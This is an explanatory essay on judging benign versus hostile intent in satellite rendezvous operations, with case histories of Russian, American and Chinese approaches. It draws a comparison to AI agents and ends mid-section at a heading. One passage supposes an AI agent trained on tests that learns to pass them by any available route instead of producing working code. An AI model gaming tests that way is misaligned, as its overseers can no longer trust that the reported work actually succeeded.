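# Telling benign from hostile intent in dual-use satellites and AI agents

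## What are dual-use satellites, and whose intent is in question?

A dual-use satellite serves both civilian and military ends. Navigation satellites guide both airliners and bombs, and a satellite that maps floods can also map troop movements. Governments have lived with that overlap since the early decades of spaceflight. They are now more troubled by spacecraft that can fly up to another satellite, inspect it, take hold of it, and then refuel it or tow it away. Such a spacecraft can also disable the satellite it visits, and a servicing mission and an attack look alike from the ground for most of the trip. A government that sees a foreign spacecraft closing on one of its satellites therefore has to judge the purpose of the visit from hardware and motion that are consistent with both.

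AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to complete many-step tasks with little supervision, raise a similar problem. An agent that can repair a computer network can also wreck it, and a record of good behaviour is consistent with more than one goal. Little published work compares the two cases directly, and the comparison quickly becomes misleading if "intent" means one thing for satellites and another for software. The satellite case is older and more concrete, and understanding it starts with how orbits work.

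### Getting near another satellite

The two regions of space that matter most are low Earth orbit and geostationary orbit. *A Lexicon for Outer Space Security*, Azcárate Ortega and Samson's 2023 glossary for UNIDIR (the United Nations' disarmament research institute) and the Secure World Foundation (a private space-policy organisation), defines low Earth orbit as below 2,000 kilometres. Imaging satellites tend to use low orbit because they take sharper pictures from closer to the Earth, and they circle the planet in roughly an hour and a half to two hours. Geostationary orbit is a single ring about 35,786 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there matches the Earth's rotation, so it appears to stay over one spot, which suits broadcasting, communications and weather monitoring.

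A satellite in a lower orbit goes round the Earth faster, so it always gains on a higher one. On a circular orbit at distance a from the Earth's centre, each lap takes a time T = 2π√(a³/μ), where μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity. For small differences in height, the lower satellite gains 3π times the difference on each lap, or a little over nine kilometres for every kilometre of height. A spacecraft that fires its engine to speed up towards a target ahead climbs into a higher, slower orbit and falls behind. To catch up, it has to drop lower, wait, and climb back at the right moment.

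Changing direction takes more fuel. Two orbits of the same size can lie at an angle to each other, and turning a satellite's path by an angle θ requires a change in velocity of 2v sin(θ/2), where v is its speed. In low orbit, a single degree takes about 130 metres per second, a large change for a spacecraft that may do its final manoeuvring at centimetres per second.

Satellites in low orbit sometimes pass close to one another by accident, but usually at kilometres per second, so they separate almost at once. *Getting in Your Space* (Reesman and Rogers, 2018), a study from the non-profit Aerospace Corporation, counts two satellites as near each other when the distance between them is on the order of kilometres and their relative speed is on the order of metres per second. Satellites in low orbit rarely meet both conditions unless someone planned it. Geostationary satellites all travel in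 the same direction at nearly the same speed, so an uncontrolled one can drift slowly past its neighbours, but stopping beside a chosen neighbour still takes fuel and planning. When one satellite stays near another for a long time, that is therefore good evidence that someone intended it to, but much weaker evidence of why.

Engineers call such a visit a rendezvous and proximity operation (RPO), a planned series of manoeuvres that brings one spacecraft near another and keeps it there for a time.

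1. *Plane match.* The chaser, the spacecraft that does the approaching, tilts its orbit until it lies in the same plane as the target's.
2. *Phasing.* The chaser flies slightly lower or higher than the target, so that the gap along the track shrinks lap by lap.
3. *Approach.* It closes the last kilometres in stages, pausing while controllers or onboard software check its position.
4. *Hold.* It stays beside the target, or circles it, for as long as the job takes. Any docking or grasping happens here.
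5. *Retreat.* It backs away onto a path that will not lead to a collision even if its engine or radio then fails.

The International Space Station has detailed rules for close approaches. Reesman and Rogers describe an approach ellipsoid that extends four kilometres ahead of and behind the station, and two kilometres in the other directions. Inside it is a declared 200-metre keep-out zone, which visitors may enter only with consent and along a set corridor. For the station's robotic arm to catch it, a cargo craft must hold its grapple fitting within a sphere of about 30 centimetres for up to two minutes. A visitor that has to break off its approach must leave the ellipsoid within 90 minutes, on a path that stays free of collision for 24 hours.

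The station and its visitors exchange position and health data throughout the operation, so engineers call it "cooperative". A dead satellite sends no data, so a spacecraft sent to remove it relies on its own sensors. Engineers call that job non-cooperative even if the satellite's owner has agreed to the removal and paid for it. An observer could therefore expect radio silence between two spacecraft during an honest clean-up job as well as during an attack.

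### One spacecraft, four errands

The Mission Robotic Vehicle, which left Cape Canaveral on 21 July 2026, shows how much harmless and harmful RPOs have in common. *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites technology to launch in 2026* (2026), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes the agency's dexterous robotic payload on a spacecraft from SpaceLogistics, a Northrop Grumman subsidiary that sells satellite servicing. After the launch, NASA reported that the vehicle was on its way to geosynchronous orbit to service spacecraft there. According to the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, it carries cameras and infrared sensors for the approach, and two robotic arms with tool changers for capture, inspection and upgrades. Its operators can add new tools after launch.

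To inspect a satellite, a vehicle of this kind matches its orbital plane and phase, approaches, holds at a distance with its cameras running, and retreats. To refuel the same satellite, it would go through the same steps but move in closer during the hold, grip the satellite with an arm and connect a fuel line. DARPA's Orbital Express mission demonstrated these operations in 2007 with two spacecraft that met autonomously from as far as 200 kilometres apart, passed hydrazine fuel between them and replaced a battery.

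To remove debris, a satellite must grip the object firmly and then fire its engine. Secure World Foundation's *Commercial and Civil Robotic Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024) reports that China's Shijian-21 docked with a defunct Chinese navigation satellite, towed it in January 2022 to a disposal orbit above the geostationary ring, then released it and returned.

An attacker could snap off an antenna with the same grip a servicing satellite uses, or drag a working satellite out of position with the same tow. Azcárate Ortega and Samson list a robotic arm as one way a co-orbital anti-satellite weapon (one that attacks from orbit rather than from the ground) might damage or disable its target. They also count a servicing satellite as such a weapon if its operator uses it that way, whatever it was designed for. They add that these weapons can lie dormant for some time after launch, so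 a satellite that has shown no hostile behavior in orbit could still be one. Servicing and attack look different only at the point of contact or just before it, when an owner who waited for certainty would have little time left to act.

A visit can also cause harm that nobody intended. In 2005 NASA sent a spacecraft called DART to manoeuvre, without human control, around MUBLCOM, a US military communications satellite. DART flew as planned for eight hours, then began using more propellant than expected, and at some point it bumped into MUBLCOM. Both survived. An official inquiry blamed a malfunction in the automated rendezvous system, but export controls and classification rules kept some details from the public. Nearly two decades later, the Secure World Foundation still gives the malfunction as the cause in its narrative but marks the event "unclear if offensive test" in its summary table,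 even though both spacecraft were American and the collision had been officially investigated.

### Capability, conduct and intent

Diplomats have tended to call all these machines "dual use". In *Current and future space-to-space threats by States to space systems*, a statement to a UN working group, Azcárate Ortega (2022) argued for two terms because governments have two different worries. She took the two terms from the law of targeting, which governs what armed forces may attack. Under that law, an object can become a military objective through its use (its present function) or its purpose (its intended future use).

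Dual-use satellites, in this scheme, do both civilian and military work, either simultaneously or at different times. The worry is that an enemy will attack them because of their military use and cut off the civilians who also depend on them. Dual-purpose satellites perform a harmless job, such as servicing or debris removal, but could harm other spacecraft. Here the worry is that someone will use the satellite itself to attack. A spacecraft with a robotic arm would need only a different command to do this, though Azcárate Ortega's word "repurposing" may suggest a refit.

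The categories overlap. Any satellite that can manoeuvre could in principle ram another, though she thinks this unlikely because it would be impractical and very costly. A servicer that refuels military satellites has a military use as well as the potential to cause harm. Not everyone has adopted the distinction, and *Navigating Duality in Space*, a RAND Corporation study by McClintock, Glickstein and colleagues (2026), found no universally accepted definition even of "dual use". The distinction is still useful because intent is hard to judge mainly for dual-purpose spacecraft, whereas an army's use of satellite navigation can be recognised without judging the operator's intent.

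Some delegations at the UN call dual-purpose spacecraft "capability neutral". Azcárate Ortega explains that a robotic arm alone endangers nobody, and that governments feel threatened because they cannot tell what the operator means to do with it. This uncertainty is central to a long dispute over how to define a space weapon. Some governments favour a definition that covers any object in space "produced or converted" to damage or disrupt other objects. Azcárate Ortega and Samson report two objections: the definition leaves out weapons on the ground, and it ignores cases in which only the user's intent decides whether an object does harm. The second objection looks hard to meet, because a servicing satellite that tears the solar panel off another satellite may have been neither produced nor converted to do that.

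A system's capability is what it could do, whatever its owner intends, and the evidence for it is in the hardware. Its conduct is what it actually does, which radars and telescopes can track. Hostile intent is the aim of doing harm, which observers have to infer before any harm occurs. The field's terms partly reflect these distinctions. Space situational awareness means tracking and characterising objects in orbit, while "space domain awareness", for those who distinguish the two, also includes assessing what the actors intend. In *Shared risks*, a 2019 UNIDIR paper, Porras named unclear intentions as one of three problems common to the technologies that can threaten satellites, and considered it worst when armed forces use them.

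The law sets a threshold for inferring hostile intent but doesn't provide a method for doing so. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack. On Azcárate Ortega's reading, a government may strike a dual-purpose spacecraft in anticipation of such an attack only if there is a reasonable probability that the operator will use it to cause harm. The mere possibility of harm, which exists with any servicing satellite, is not enough.

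### Hostile act and hostile intent

Armed forces have had to write instructions for judging intent, since a commander who waits for proof may lose the ship. The US standing rules of engagement tell American commanders when they may use force, and the 2005 text, released in redacted form under freedom-of-information law (Department of Defense, 2023), defines the two central terms. A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that it has designated for protection, or force that directly impedes the mission of US forces. *Hostile intent* is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of these targets, or the threat of force to impede the mission. Either one gives a unit's commander the right and the obligation to defend the unit.

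So the rules allow force before anyone has fired, if the threatened force is imminent. Commanders are to judge imminence from "all facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time", and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". This standard is still narrower than the everyday idea of a hostile purpose. A satellite might sit for a year beside an early-warning spacecraft, under orders to disable it if war breaks out. Its operator plainly has a hostile purpose, but it is debatable whether there is a threat of imminent force in any given week of that year, and an outside observer would have to judge without seeing the orders.

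The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a version that any country's forces could use. It requires an identifiable threat, consisting of both capability and intention, for a finding of hostile intent. It gives examples of behaviour that might reveal intent, but no conclusive checklist. The examples include aiming weapons, closing within weapon range, passing on targeting information, and failing to respond to a challenge. The handbook also suggests ways to test the other side's intent, such as sending a radio query, giving a warning, or changing course to see whether the other side maintains an attack profile.

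That list is based on ships and aircraft, and it applies poorly to servicing satellites. Servicers routinely come within arm's reach of other satellites. They have no crew to hail, although one government can telephone another. The target can change course to see whether it is followed, but each maneuver uses fuel, and a diligent inspector might follow just as a weapon would.

The American rules include an appendix of indicators of hostile intent in space, but the released copy omits the chart that lists them. The released introduction warns that the chart is not a "checklist" and that its entries, singly or together, "might lead a commander to determine" hostile intent. Other released passages require a commander to consider how good the available information about events in orbit is before using force. They also state a preference for effects that are localised, reversible and temporary,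 and allow whoever controls a threatened satellite to move it out of the way.

For aircraft, the Department of Defense text lists innocent explanations that a commander should consider first. The aircraft may be in distress, its crew may be lost, hijackers may have taken it over, or it may be derelict, with nobody in control.

### Three bearers of intent

Those last entries distinguish the machine from the people responsible for it. An approaching airliner can be dangerous even if its airline, manufacturer and captain intend no harm. The same distinction applies to satellites and AI agents, where a purpose can be sought in three places: the state or other party that commands the machine, the people who designed it, and the objective the machine itself pursues. This division is an inference from the cases, not a standard scheme in space law or AI research.

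For a satellite, the intent that matters most is that of whoever commands it. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and obliges it to authorise and continually supervise them. If a company's servicing satellite damaged a foreign satellite, the company's government would therefore be responsible. But the commander may not be the registered owner. Azcárate Ortega and Samson describe attacks that feed false commands to a spacecraft or target its control system. If such an attack succeeded, the intent would be the intruder's, and the owner could truthfully deny any hostile intent.

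The people who design a satellite may have a different purpose from those who later command it. The builders of a debris remover may have cared only about removing debris. Their purpose is evidence of what the satellite does well and how its owners expected to use it, but whoever commands it ten years later can use it for something else. Military funding is an equally poor guide to hostile intent. DARPA funds the robotic payload on the Mission Robotic Vehicle, whose announced work is servicing satellites.

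The last possibility is that the intent is the machine's own. Spacecraft already act without waiting for people, but they are usually carrying out a plan that people chose, as Orbital Express did. Its planners marked points in each sequence of actions at which the spacecraft would stop and wait for "authority to proceed", and ground operators chose which of those stops to enforce. Reesman and Rogers describe seven resulting levels of autonomy, from level 0, where people on the ground decided whether to allow each action, to level 6, where the spacecraft ran through several sequences, potentially with no contact at all.

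During one planned manoeuvre, the sensor computer failed, the navigation system began to reject new information, and small errors compounded until the two spacecraft could track each other only poorly. This was hazardous, but it was a failure to carry out the operators' purpose rather than the pursuit of a different one. DART's collision was a similar failure. For satellites flown in this way, a question about the machine's intent is nearly always a question about its operator's intent, with malfunction and intrusion as the exceptions to check.

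That step may not work for an AI agent. Orbital Express followed sequences that its planners had laid down, but nobody specifies a modern AI model's objectives in that way. Developers train the model by adjusting an enormous number of internal numerical settings until its outputs score well on examples and practice tasks. Training rewards behaviour, and more than one objective can produce the rewarded behaviour. For example, an agent that scores whenever its code passes a set of tests might end up with the goal of producing code that works, or of passing the tests by any available route. On most tasks nobody could tell which, but the two goals would lead to different behaviour if a shortcut let the agent pass the tests without working code. "Goal" here means an outcome that the system tends to bring about across varied circumstances, and implies no awareness or desire. Finding out how often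 trained agents end up with goals their developers did not choose requires experiments.

The user who instructs an AI agent is roughly comparable to the state that commands a satellite, and the agent's developer to the satellite's designer. The agent's learned objective has no close counterpart in a servicer like Orbital Express, though a future servicer that ran on a trained model would have one. A foreign government that obtained a satellite operator's complete orders would learn most of what there is to know about the purpose of an approach, whereas an AI agent might be pursuing something other than what its developer's instructions say, even if the developer disclosed all of them and every one was sincere.

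## How have governments read each other's close approaches?

With satellites, the doubt is nearly always about the operator's purpose, and governments have been guessing at one another's for almost fifty years. More governments now fly, or want to fly, spacecraft that others will find suspicious. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) lists thirteen countries that are developing ways to disrupt or destroy satellites, with Germany the newest addition. The United States, Russia and China have the most significant arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). The other nine countries are Britain, France, Israel, Iran, India, Japan, Australia and the two Koreas.

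The count includes jamming, cyberattack, lasers and missiles fired from the ground as well as weapons that attack from orbit, so a country can be counted for having a jammer even if its satellites never approach another country's. The same editors found that only non-destructive methods are being used in current wars. There is no public case of one country using a close approach to disable another's satellite, so the recorded suspicions have rarely been confirmed by an attack.

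### The Space Shuttle as a suspected weapon

One of the earliest formal objections concerned a vehicle that had not yet flown. American and Soviet delegations held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons, in Helsinki, Bern and Vienna, between June 1978 and June 1979. The Soviet Union had been testing an interceptor satellite in orbit since 1968. Washington considered it operational, according to *ASAT Arms Control* (1985), a history by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress at the time. The newer American weapon had not yet had a flight test.

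The Soviet side nevertheless wanted any agreement to cover the American Space Shuttle. The State Department's *Preface* to the official documents of the period says that this demand and the technical definition of an anti-satellite capability both hampered the talks. The first Shuttle did not reach orbit until April 1981, so Soviet officials had its published design to interpret, not its conduct. The design was for a crewed vehicle with a robotic arm and a cargo bay big enough to bring a satellite back to Earth. The Americans replied that they had no plan to use the Shuttle as a weapon, and that it would be foolish to risk so costly and vulnerable a craft that way. This was a sensible answer, but the Soviet side had no way to check it.

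By May 1979, American and Soviet negotiators were stuck on who would decide that a satellite's purpose was hostile. The United States proposed a flat ban on damaging a space object, destroying it or changing its trajectory. The Soviet Union wanted an exception for satellites that committed "hostile acts". *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria* (1979), a report home by the chief American negotiator, Buchheim, records the argument of his Soviet counterpart, Khlestov, that a state might have minutes or hours to stop such a satellite, while withdrawing from a treaty would take weeks or months. Buchheim objected that the exception would excuse an attack on any satellite whose actions were pernicious "as construed by the side undertaking the prohibited acts". He could not take seriously a threat that appeared without warning, because nobody could build one in a day and the United States would see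 it coming. Instead of the exception, he offered consultations, amendments and, in the extreme case, withdrawal.

Khlestov then asked what a state could do against a hostile satellite if the treaty forbade all three acts. Buchheim declined to give examples and suggested that Khlestov ask his own specialists.

Two weeks later Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Soviet ambassador that the exception would make the agreement hollow, since either party could attack a satellite and simply claim to be the victim of a hostile act. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1979) sets out his talking points. The Soviet idea of hostility also covered more than physical danger. In March, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* had cited direct broadcast satellites, which beam television straight to homes, as an example of what Moscow might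 treat as "hostile" or "illegal".

The talks lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the worry about the Shuttle persisted. In August 1981 Moscow proposed a treaty against weapons in orbit, and the text expressly mentioned reusable crewed vehicles. William Stearman (1981), in *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, a memo to the US national security adviser, agreed with the State Department's intelligence bureau that the Shuttle *Columbia*'s performance may have prompted the proposal. A second Soviet draft, in 1983, would have barred crewed spacecraft from any military use. American experts disagreed about whether the Soviet Union wanted real limits or propaganda, so each side was now trying to infer the other's intentions from treaty texts as well as hardware.

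Soviet officials took seriously the idea that a Shuttle launched from Vandenberg, in California, might drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow, according to The Space Review's *Target Moscow*. No Shuttle ever launched from Vandenberg, and there is no public evidence that one attacked a satellite in thirty years of flights. But the Shuttle could capture satellites, and in November 1984 a crew brought two stranded communications satellites back to Earth.

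A milder version of the suspicion may have been right. Amateur observers concluded that a military Shuttle mission in 1990 released a stealthy satellite called Prowler, and that it then approached several Russian satellites in the geostationary ring to study them. The United States has never acknowledged Prowler, and its public catalogue lists the object as a spare rocket body, according to Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024).

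### Parking beside communications satellites

In September 2014 Russia launched a satellite known as Luch, or Olymp-K, which moved around the geostationary ring, stopping next to other operators' communications satellites. In 2015 it spent about five months between two satellites that belonged to Intelsat, a commercial operator, whose executives complained publicly that they could get no explanation from the Russian side. Florence Parly, then France's defence minister, said in 2018 that Luch had come too close to Athena-Fidus, a French and Italian military communications satellite, and called this espionage. In September 2025 Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that two Luch satellites were following Intelsat satellites that the German armed forces use.

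Eavesdropping explains Luch's stops beside other satellites better than relaying data does. "Luch" is also the name of a family of Russian relay satellites, but a relay has little reason to keep moving from one satellite to another. The beam from a ground station's nine-metre dish, at a common frequency, spreads to about a hundred kilometres wide by the time it reaches geostationary orbit. A satellite parked tens of kilometres from the intended recipient is therefore inside the beam and can pick up the same signal.

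The American satellites PAN, Mentor-4 and CLIO were launched between 2009 and 2014, and hobbyists found and tracked them without help from the US government. PAN and CLIO moved around the geostationary ring, stopping near foreign communications satellites every few months, while Mentor-4 appeared to shadow only one, Thuraya-2. Secure World Foundation concluded that all three were probably intercepting signals, and described their behaviour and likely mission as very similar to those of Russia's Luch satellite.

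The first Luch has finished its tour of the ring, according to the foundation's 2026 edition. There is no public record of physical damage to any satellite it visited. That is consistent with eavesdropping, but a satellite that could also attack but was never ordered to would have left the same record.

### The American inspectors

The United States has been more open about its Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP), a group of inspector satellites built to approach other spacecraft and observe them closely. An Air Force general revealed the programme in February 2014, five months before the first pair launched, and further pairs followed in 2016 and 2022. The satellites drift slightly above and below the geostationary ring, so they pass one spacecraft after another, and they can stop for a closer look.

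At first the US military published no data on where its GSSAP satellites were. Much of the public record comes instead from ISON, a telescope network managed by the Russian Academy of Sciences. According to ISON data, GSSAP satellites have made hundreds of manoeuvres and approached more than a dozen working satellites. Chinese researchers reported in 2023 that there had been at least 14 uncoordinated close approaches to six Chinese satellites, and described the approaches as a threat to security. *U.S. Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet* (Samson and Brett, 2025) puts the total at more than 20 close approaches, to Chinese and Russian satellites among others. Some were as close as 10 to 15 kilometres, and many took place without prior coordination.

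The two tallies give reasonably similar accounts of what happened but label it differently. Samson and Brett found no evidence that any American approach had damaged or disabled a satellite, and they treat this as the difference between these missions and orbital weapons. That test is weak because, on the public record, Luch would also pass it, as would most of the Russian satellites that American officials suspect of being weapons.

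Official assurances about earlier American missions are no easier to check. The Air Force said that XSS-11, an experimental satellite it launched in 2005, was visiting dead or inactive American objects. It has never published the satellite's positions, so outsiders cannot confirm that XSS-11 made those visits, or that it made no others. The Air Force gave more information when it wanted to be believed. In October 2019 it announced in advance that a small satellite called Mycroft would spend weeks examining S5, an American satellite that had stopped communicating, and said the purpose was to check the state of S5's solar panels.

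### Russian satellites in the plane of American ones

In low orbit, the disputed approaches have mostly been toward American satellites. Russia launched Cosmos 2542 in November 2019, and the following month Cosmos 2542 released a smaller satellite, Cosmos 2543. Russia's defence ministry said the mission was to check the condition of Russian satellites. In January 2020, amateur trackers noticed that Cosmos 2542 had synchronised its orbit with that of USA 245, an American reconnaissance satellite. General John Raymond, who then led the US Space Force, called the behaviour unusual and disturbing.

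That July, Cosmos 2543 released an object at high speed. By then it was near another Russian satellite and well away from USA 245. American and British military leaders said this was plainly a weapons test. Moscow said its satellite had been inspecting a Russian one and had threatened nobody. Of the later events in this record, the release comes closest to settling an earlier question, but it settles only part of it. Inspecting a friendly satellite does not obviously require a fast projectile, so the release is good evidence that the pair carried something usable as a weapon, but poor evidence that Russia had planned to use it on USA 245 six months before.

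Three more Russian satellites have since entered the same orbital planes as American reconnaissance satellites. One of them, Cosmos 2588, was launched on 23 May 2025 into the plane of USA 338. Breaking Defense's *Russia's new Cosmos satellite orbiting near US sat, piques ASAT fears* (2025) reported a calculation by the tracking company Slingshot Aerospace that the two would pass each other about every four days, at distances down to 93.9 kilometres. These passes are much less close than a rendezvous. Reesman and Rogers's standard for proximity is a distance of kilometres and a speed of metres per second, but a height gap of 93.9 kilometres implies a relative speed of about fifty metres per second if both orbits are nearly circular.

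Sharing a plane still matters, because changing planes is the part of an approach that takes the most fuel. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns each orbital plane at a rate that depends on the orbit's height and tilt, so two satellites at different heights usually drift out of a common plane. Marco Langbroek, an astronomer at Delft University of Technology, thought that Russia had chosen the orbits of two earlier satellites, Cosmos 2558 and Cosmos 2576, to prevent this drift. Both were still in their targets' planes in 2025, Cosmos 2558 after more than two years. He asked what would be left to inspect after so long, and suspected that the satellites were "sleeping interceptors". An American tracking expert, who declined to be named, gave this a moderate to high probability. Moscow denies that the satellites are weapons.

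Langbroek's argument shows that Russia wants lasting access to these satellites, and coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The argument is less persuasive about the purpose of that access. An intelligence service might want to watch a reconnaissance satellite for years, because the satellite keeps working, manoeuvring and transmitting throughout. Mentor-4 stayed beside Thuraya-2 for a long time, and nobody infers from this that it must be a weapon. Langbroek thought the Cosmos 2542 and 2543 mission looked like an inspection, yet that is the mission that released a projectile. He suspects the later missions because of how long they have stayed.

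US Space Command, the military headquarters responsible for operations in orbit, was more careful than some commentators. It confirmed that Russia had put a satellite near an American one, said that Russia continues to develop and deploy systems that threaten others in space, and promised to keep watching. It did not call Cosmos 2588 a weapon or name the American satellite, whose orbit the United States leaves out of its public catalogue. Nobody outside government could assess the complaint until independent observers identified the American satellite.

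### Shijian-21 and Shijian-25

China launched Shijian-21 in October 2021 and said it would test ways to reduce space debris. In January 2022, the satellite towed a dead navigation satellite, BeiDou-2 G2, up to a disposal orbit. ExoAnalytic Solutions, an American company that tracks satellites by telescope, observed the tow.

China's conduct matched its declaration unusually well, since the tow removed a dead Chinese satellite from a valuable stretch of orbit. The tow also proved that China could grip an uncooperative satellite and move it thousands of kilometres, which an attacker would need to practise. Foreign observers who had doubted the stated purpose now had reason to believe it, but also had more reason to worry about the capability.

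Shijian-25 followed in January 2025. Chinese state media announced it as a test of refuelling in orbit, and China said little more. In June, telescopes observed it manoeuvring close to Shijian-21, and trackers reported that the two had docked. They separated in November. Nivedita Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that the manoeuvres led American experts to speculate about the mission, and she blames the speculation on the lack of information from Beijing.

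Secure World Foundation calls the episode a "likely" refuelling experiment. The caution is reasonable, because two docked satellites look like a single point of light from the ground and no telescope can see fuel pass between them. Shijian-21 plausibly needed fuel after its long tow, and the pair stayed together for months, which is consistent with a cautious first attempt. China could have removed most of the doubt with a short technical statement about what it had transferred and when.

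### Names for one's own satellites and other people's

Governments describe close approaches differently depending on who makes them. In March 2025 some US officials said China was practising "dogfighting" in space, after five spacecraft manoeuvred around one another. Raju objects that the word belongs to aerial combat, that all five were Chinese, and that nothing in the manoeuvres showed preparation for a fight. She contrasts this with two joint operations later that year. An American satellite moved close to a British military communications satellite in September, reportedly to inspect it, and American and French satellites practised together in December. The governments involved called both successful.

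She is right about the double standard, but her point about ownership is weaker than it seems, because armed forces train against their own side. The Soviet Union tested its interceptors against Soviet targets and publicly described the flights as scientific research, so a manoeuvre among friendly satellites could be a rehearsal for an attack. The joint Western operations could be rehearsals too, and *Breaking Defense* reported one of them as practice under a joint space war plan.

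The United States plans pursuits in orbit that could easily be described as dogfighting if another country planned them. In 2024 the Space Force announced an exercise called Victus Haze, in which one company's spacecraft would play the intruder and another company would launch a second spacecraft at short notice to chase and inspect it. The two would then swap roles. Samson and Brett list the programme as a step towards more manoeuvrable satellites that the United States can deploy quickly.

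According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward 'Bodyguard' Satellites*, Japan, France, India and Germany are planning or building "bodyguard" satellites to protect their other spacecraft. A bodyguard has to be able to approach a suspicious spacecraft and act against it. Secure World Foundation notes that these satellites have co-orbital capabilities, so they could attack as well as defend. A foreign government whose spacecraft was approached would see the bodyguard as an interceptor.

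Journalists and analysts pick up these habits too. The Breaking Defense article on Cosmos 2588 uses "neighborhood watch" for both countries' satellites, but presents it as Moscow's claim about the Russian ones and as fact about GSSAP. The choice of subject can also skew coverage. *Space Threat Assessment 2025* (Swope, Bingen and colleagues, 2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, assesses *foreign* weapons that threaten American interests. That is a legitimate brief, but a reader who relied on the report would find few American inspector satellites in it. CSIS held its 2026 discussion of the subject, *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), with Secure World Foundation, which does cover the United States. The discussion's summary of the past year's concerns still mentions increasingly sophisticated Chinese approaches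 in geosynchronous orbit and no American ones.

### Conduct or ownership?

The Soviet objection to the Shuttle rested entirely on its design and owner, because there was no conduct to judge. The case against Luch rests on its stops beside communications satellites, which would suggest eavesdropping whoever owned it. Analysts reached the same conclusion about the American satellites PAN and CLIO. Ownership affected how loudly governments complained but had little effect on what independent observers thought the satellites were doing.

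Most of the other cases mix the two, and the owner's identity becomes influential when the conduct is ambiguous. Suppose, for illustration, that a manoeuvre is twice as likely to come from a weapon as from an inspector. An observer who initially gave a 10 per cent chance that the satellite was a weapon should now give about 18 per cent. Another, who distrusted the owner and began at 60 per cent, should now give 75 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same tracking data, yet they end up slightly further apart than they began. If the manoeuvre is equally likely from either kind of satellite, neither observer should change their estimate, and their conclusions will depend on what they already believed about the owner.

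It is still reasonable to consider who owns a satellite, because a country's past behaviour is evidence. The 2020 projectile is relevant when another Cosmos satellite lines up with an American one. But nationality is a crude guide. The United States, Russia, China and India have all left debris in orbit from tests of anti-satellite weapons, so a record of building such weapons hardly distinguishes the main suspects from the countries accusing them. The history of a particular type of spacecraft is more useful. Slingshot's database lists Cosmos 2588 as a probable member of Nivelir, a Russian series of military inspection satellites, and analysts place Cosmos 2543, which released the 2020 projectile, in the same series. If they are right, there is reason to suspect Cosmos 2588 because of its type's record, and that record would deserve the same weight if another country had built the satellite.

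## What did tracking show about Russia's approach to a radar satellite in October 2026?

On 16 October 2026 a Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2612, came up behind a commercial satellite called ICEYE-X36. It stayed within five kilometres for more than forty hours and then backed away. X36 uses radar to form images, so it works at night and through cloud. It is registered in the US and belongs to the American arm of ICEYE, a Finnish company that supplies imagery to Ukraine's defence ministry. Russia was at war with Ukraine, so a possible hostile motive was obvious.

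The orbits of both satellites are public, whereas the United States withholds those of the reconnaissance satellites that earlier Russian inspector satellites approached. In *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612*, Buitrago Montenegro (2026), of the astronomical observatory at Colombia's national university, used the public orbital data to reconstruct the encounter. He designed the study so that it could have found the approach to be an accident.

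### Five months of manoeuvres

Russia launched Cosmos 2612 on 16 April 2026, on the same rocket as five other satellites. At first its orbital plane lay about 3° from X36's. The Earth's bulge turned the two planes at slightly different rates. This drift used no fuel and brought the planes within about 0.9° of each other by mid-May. On 15 and 16 May, Cosmos 2612 changed the tilt of its orbit from 96.96° to 97.86°, almost exactly matching X36's 97.84°.

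Other satellites from the same launch made similar moves. COMSPOC, a company that makes satellite-tracking software, told the space magazine Supercluster that the plane changes were "highly unusual". The company put the closest pass by one of these satellites, Cosmos 2614, at 43 kilometres on 29 May.

Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks satellites, thought coincidence was possible because so many satellites fly at heights of 500 to 550 kilometres, according to Meduza's *Four Russian military satellites came within 13 kilometers of a radar satellite*. Marco Langbroek, the Delft astronomer who suspected earlier Cosmos satellites of being interceptors, also doubted at first that the approach was deliberate. He explained in *KOSMOS 2612 and ICEYE-X36* (2026), on his blog SatTrackCam Leiden, that the orbital planes could have matched by accident and that the two satellites did not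 often come close. He changed his mind when Cosmos 2612 began to manoeuvre again on 30 September.

The table lists the main manoeuvres that Buitrago Montenegro found. The velocity changes are minimums, because several engine firings between two published orbits look like one.

| Dates in 2026 | What Cosmos 2612 did | Velocity change |
|---|---|---|
| 15–16 May | Matched the plane of X36's orbit | 117.4 m/s |
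| 30 September | Climbed to an orbit about 47 km higher | 25.5 m/s |
| 7 October | Adjusted its tilt | 4.0 m/s |
| 10–12 October | Came back down to X36's height | 26.8 m/s |
| 15–21 October | Approached, stayed and retreated | 5.7 m/s |

The climb put Cosmos 2612 in a slower orbit, where it fell behind X36 by roughly 450 kilometres on every lap. X36 overtook it on 5 October and again six and a half days later, each time about 54 kilometres away. Soon after the second pass, Cosmos 2612 finished descending into X36's orbit, about 454 kilometres behind it. It stayed there for two days, then dropped about 2.4 kilometres and caught up.

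Cosmos 2612 stayed within five kilometres of X36 from 14:15 UTC on 16 October until 07:38 on 18 October, a period of 41.4 hours, or about 26 orbits. For the last 14.6 hours it was less than one kilometre away, and the relative speed was typically about 0.08 metres per second, or roughly 300 metres an hour. Cosmos 2612 then rose about 2.5 kilometres above X36 and had fallen about 480 kilometres behind it by 20 October.

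Cosmos 2612 changed its velocity by a total of at least 174 to 180 metres per second between May and October, depending on how one counts engine firings that partly cancel each other. A servicing spacecraft would have taken the same steps.

### Taking the manoeuvres away

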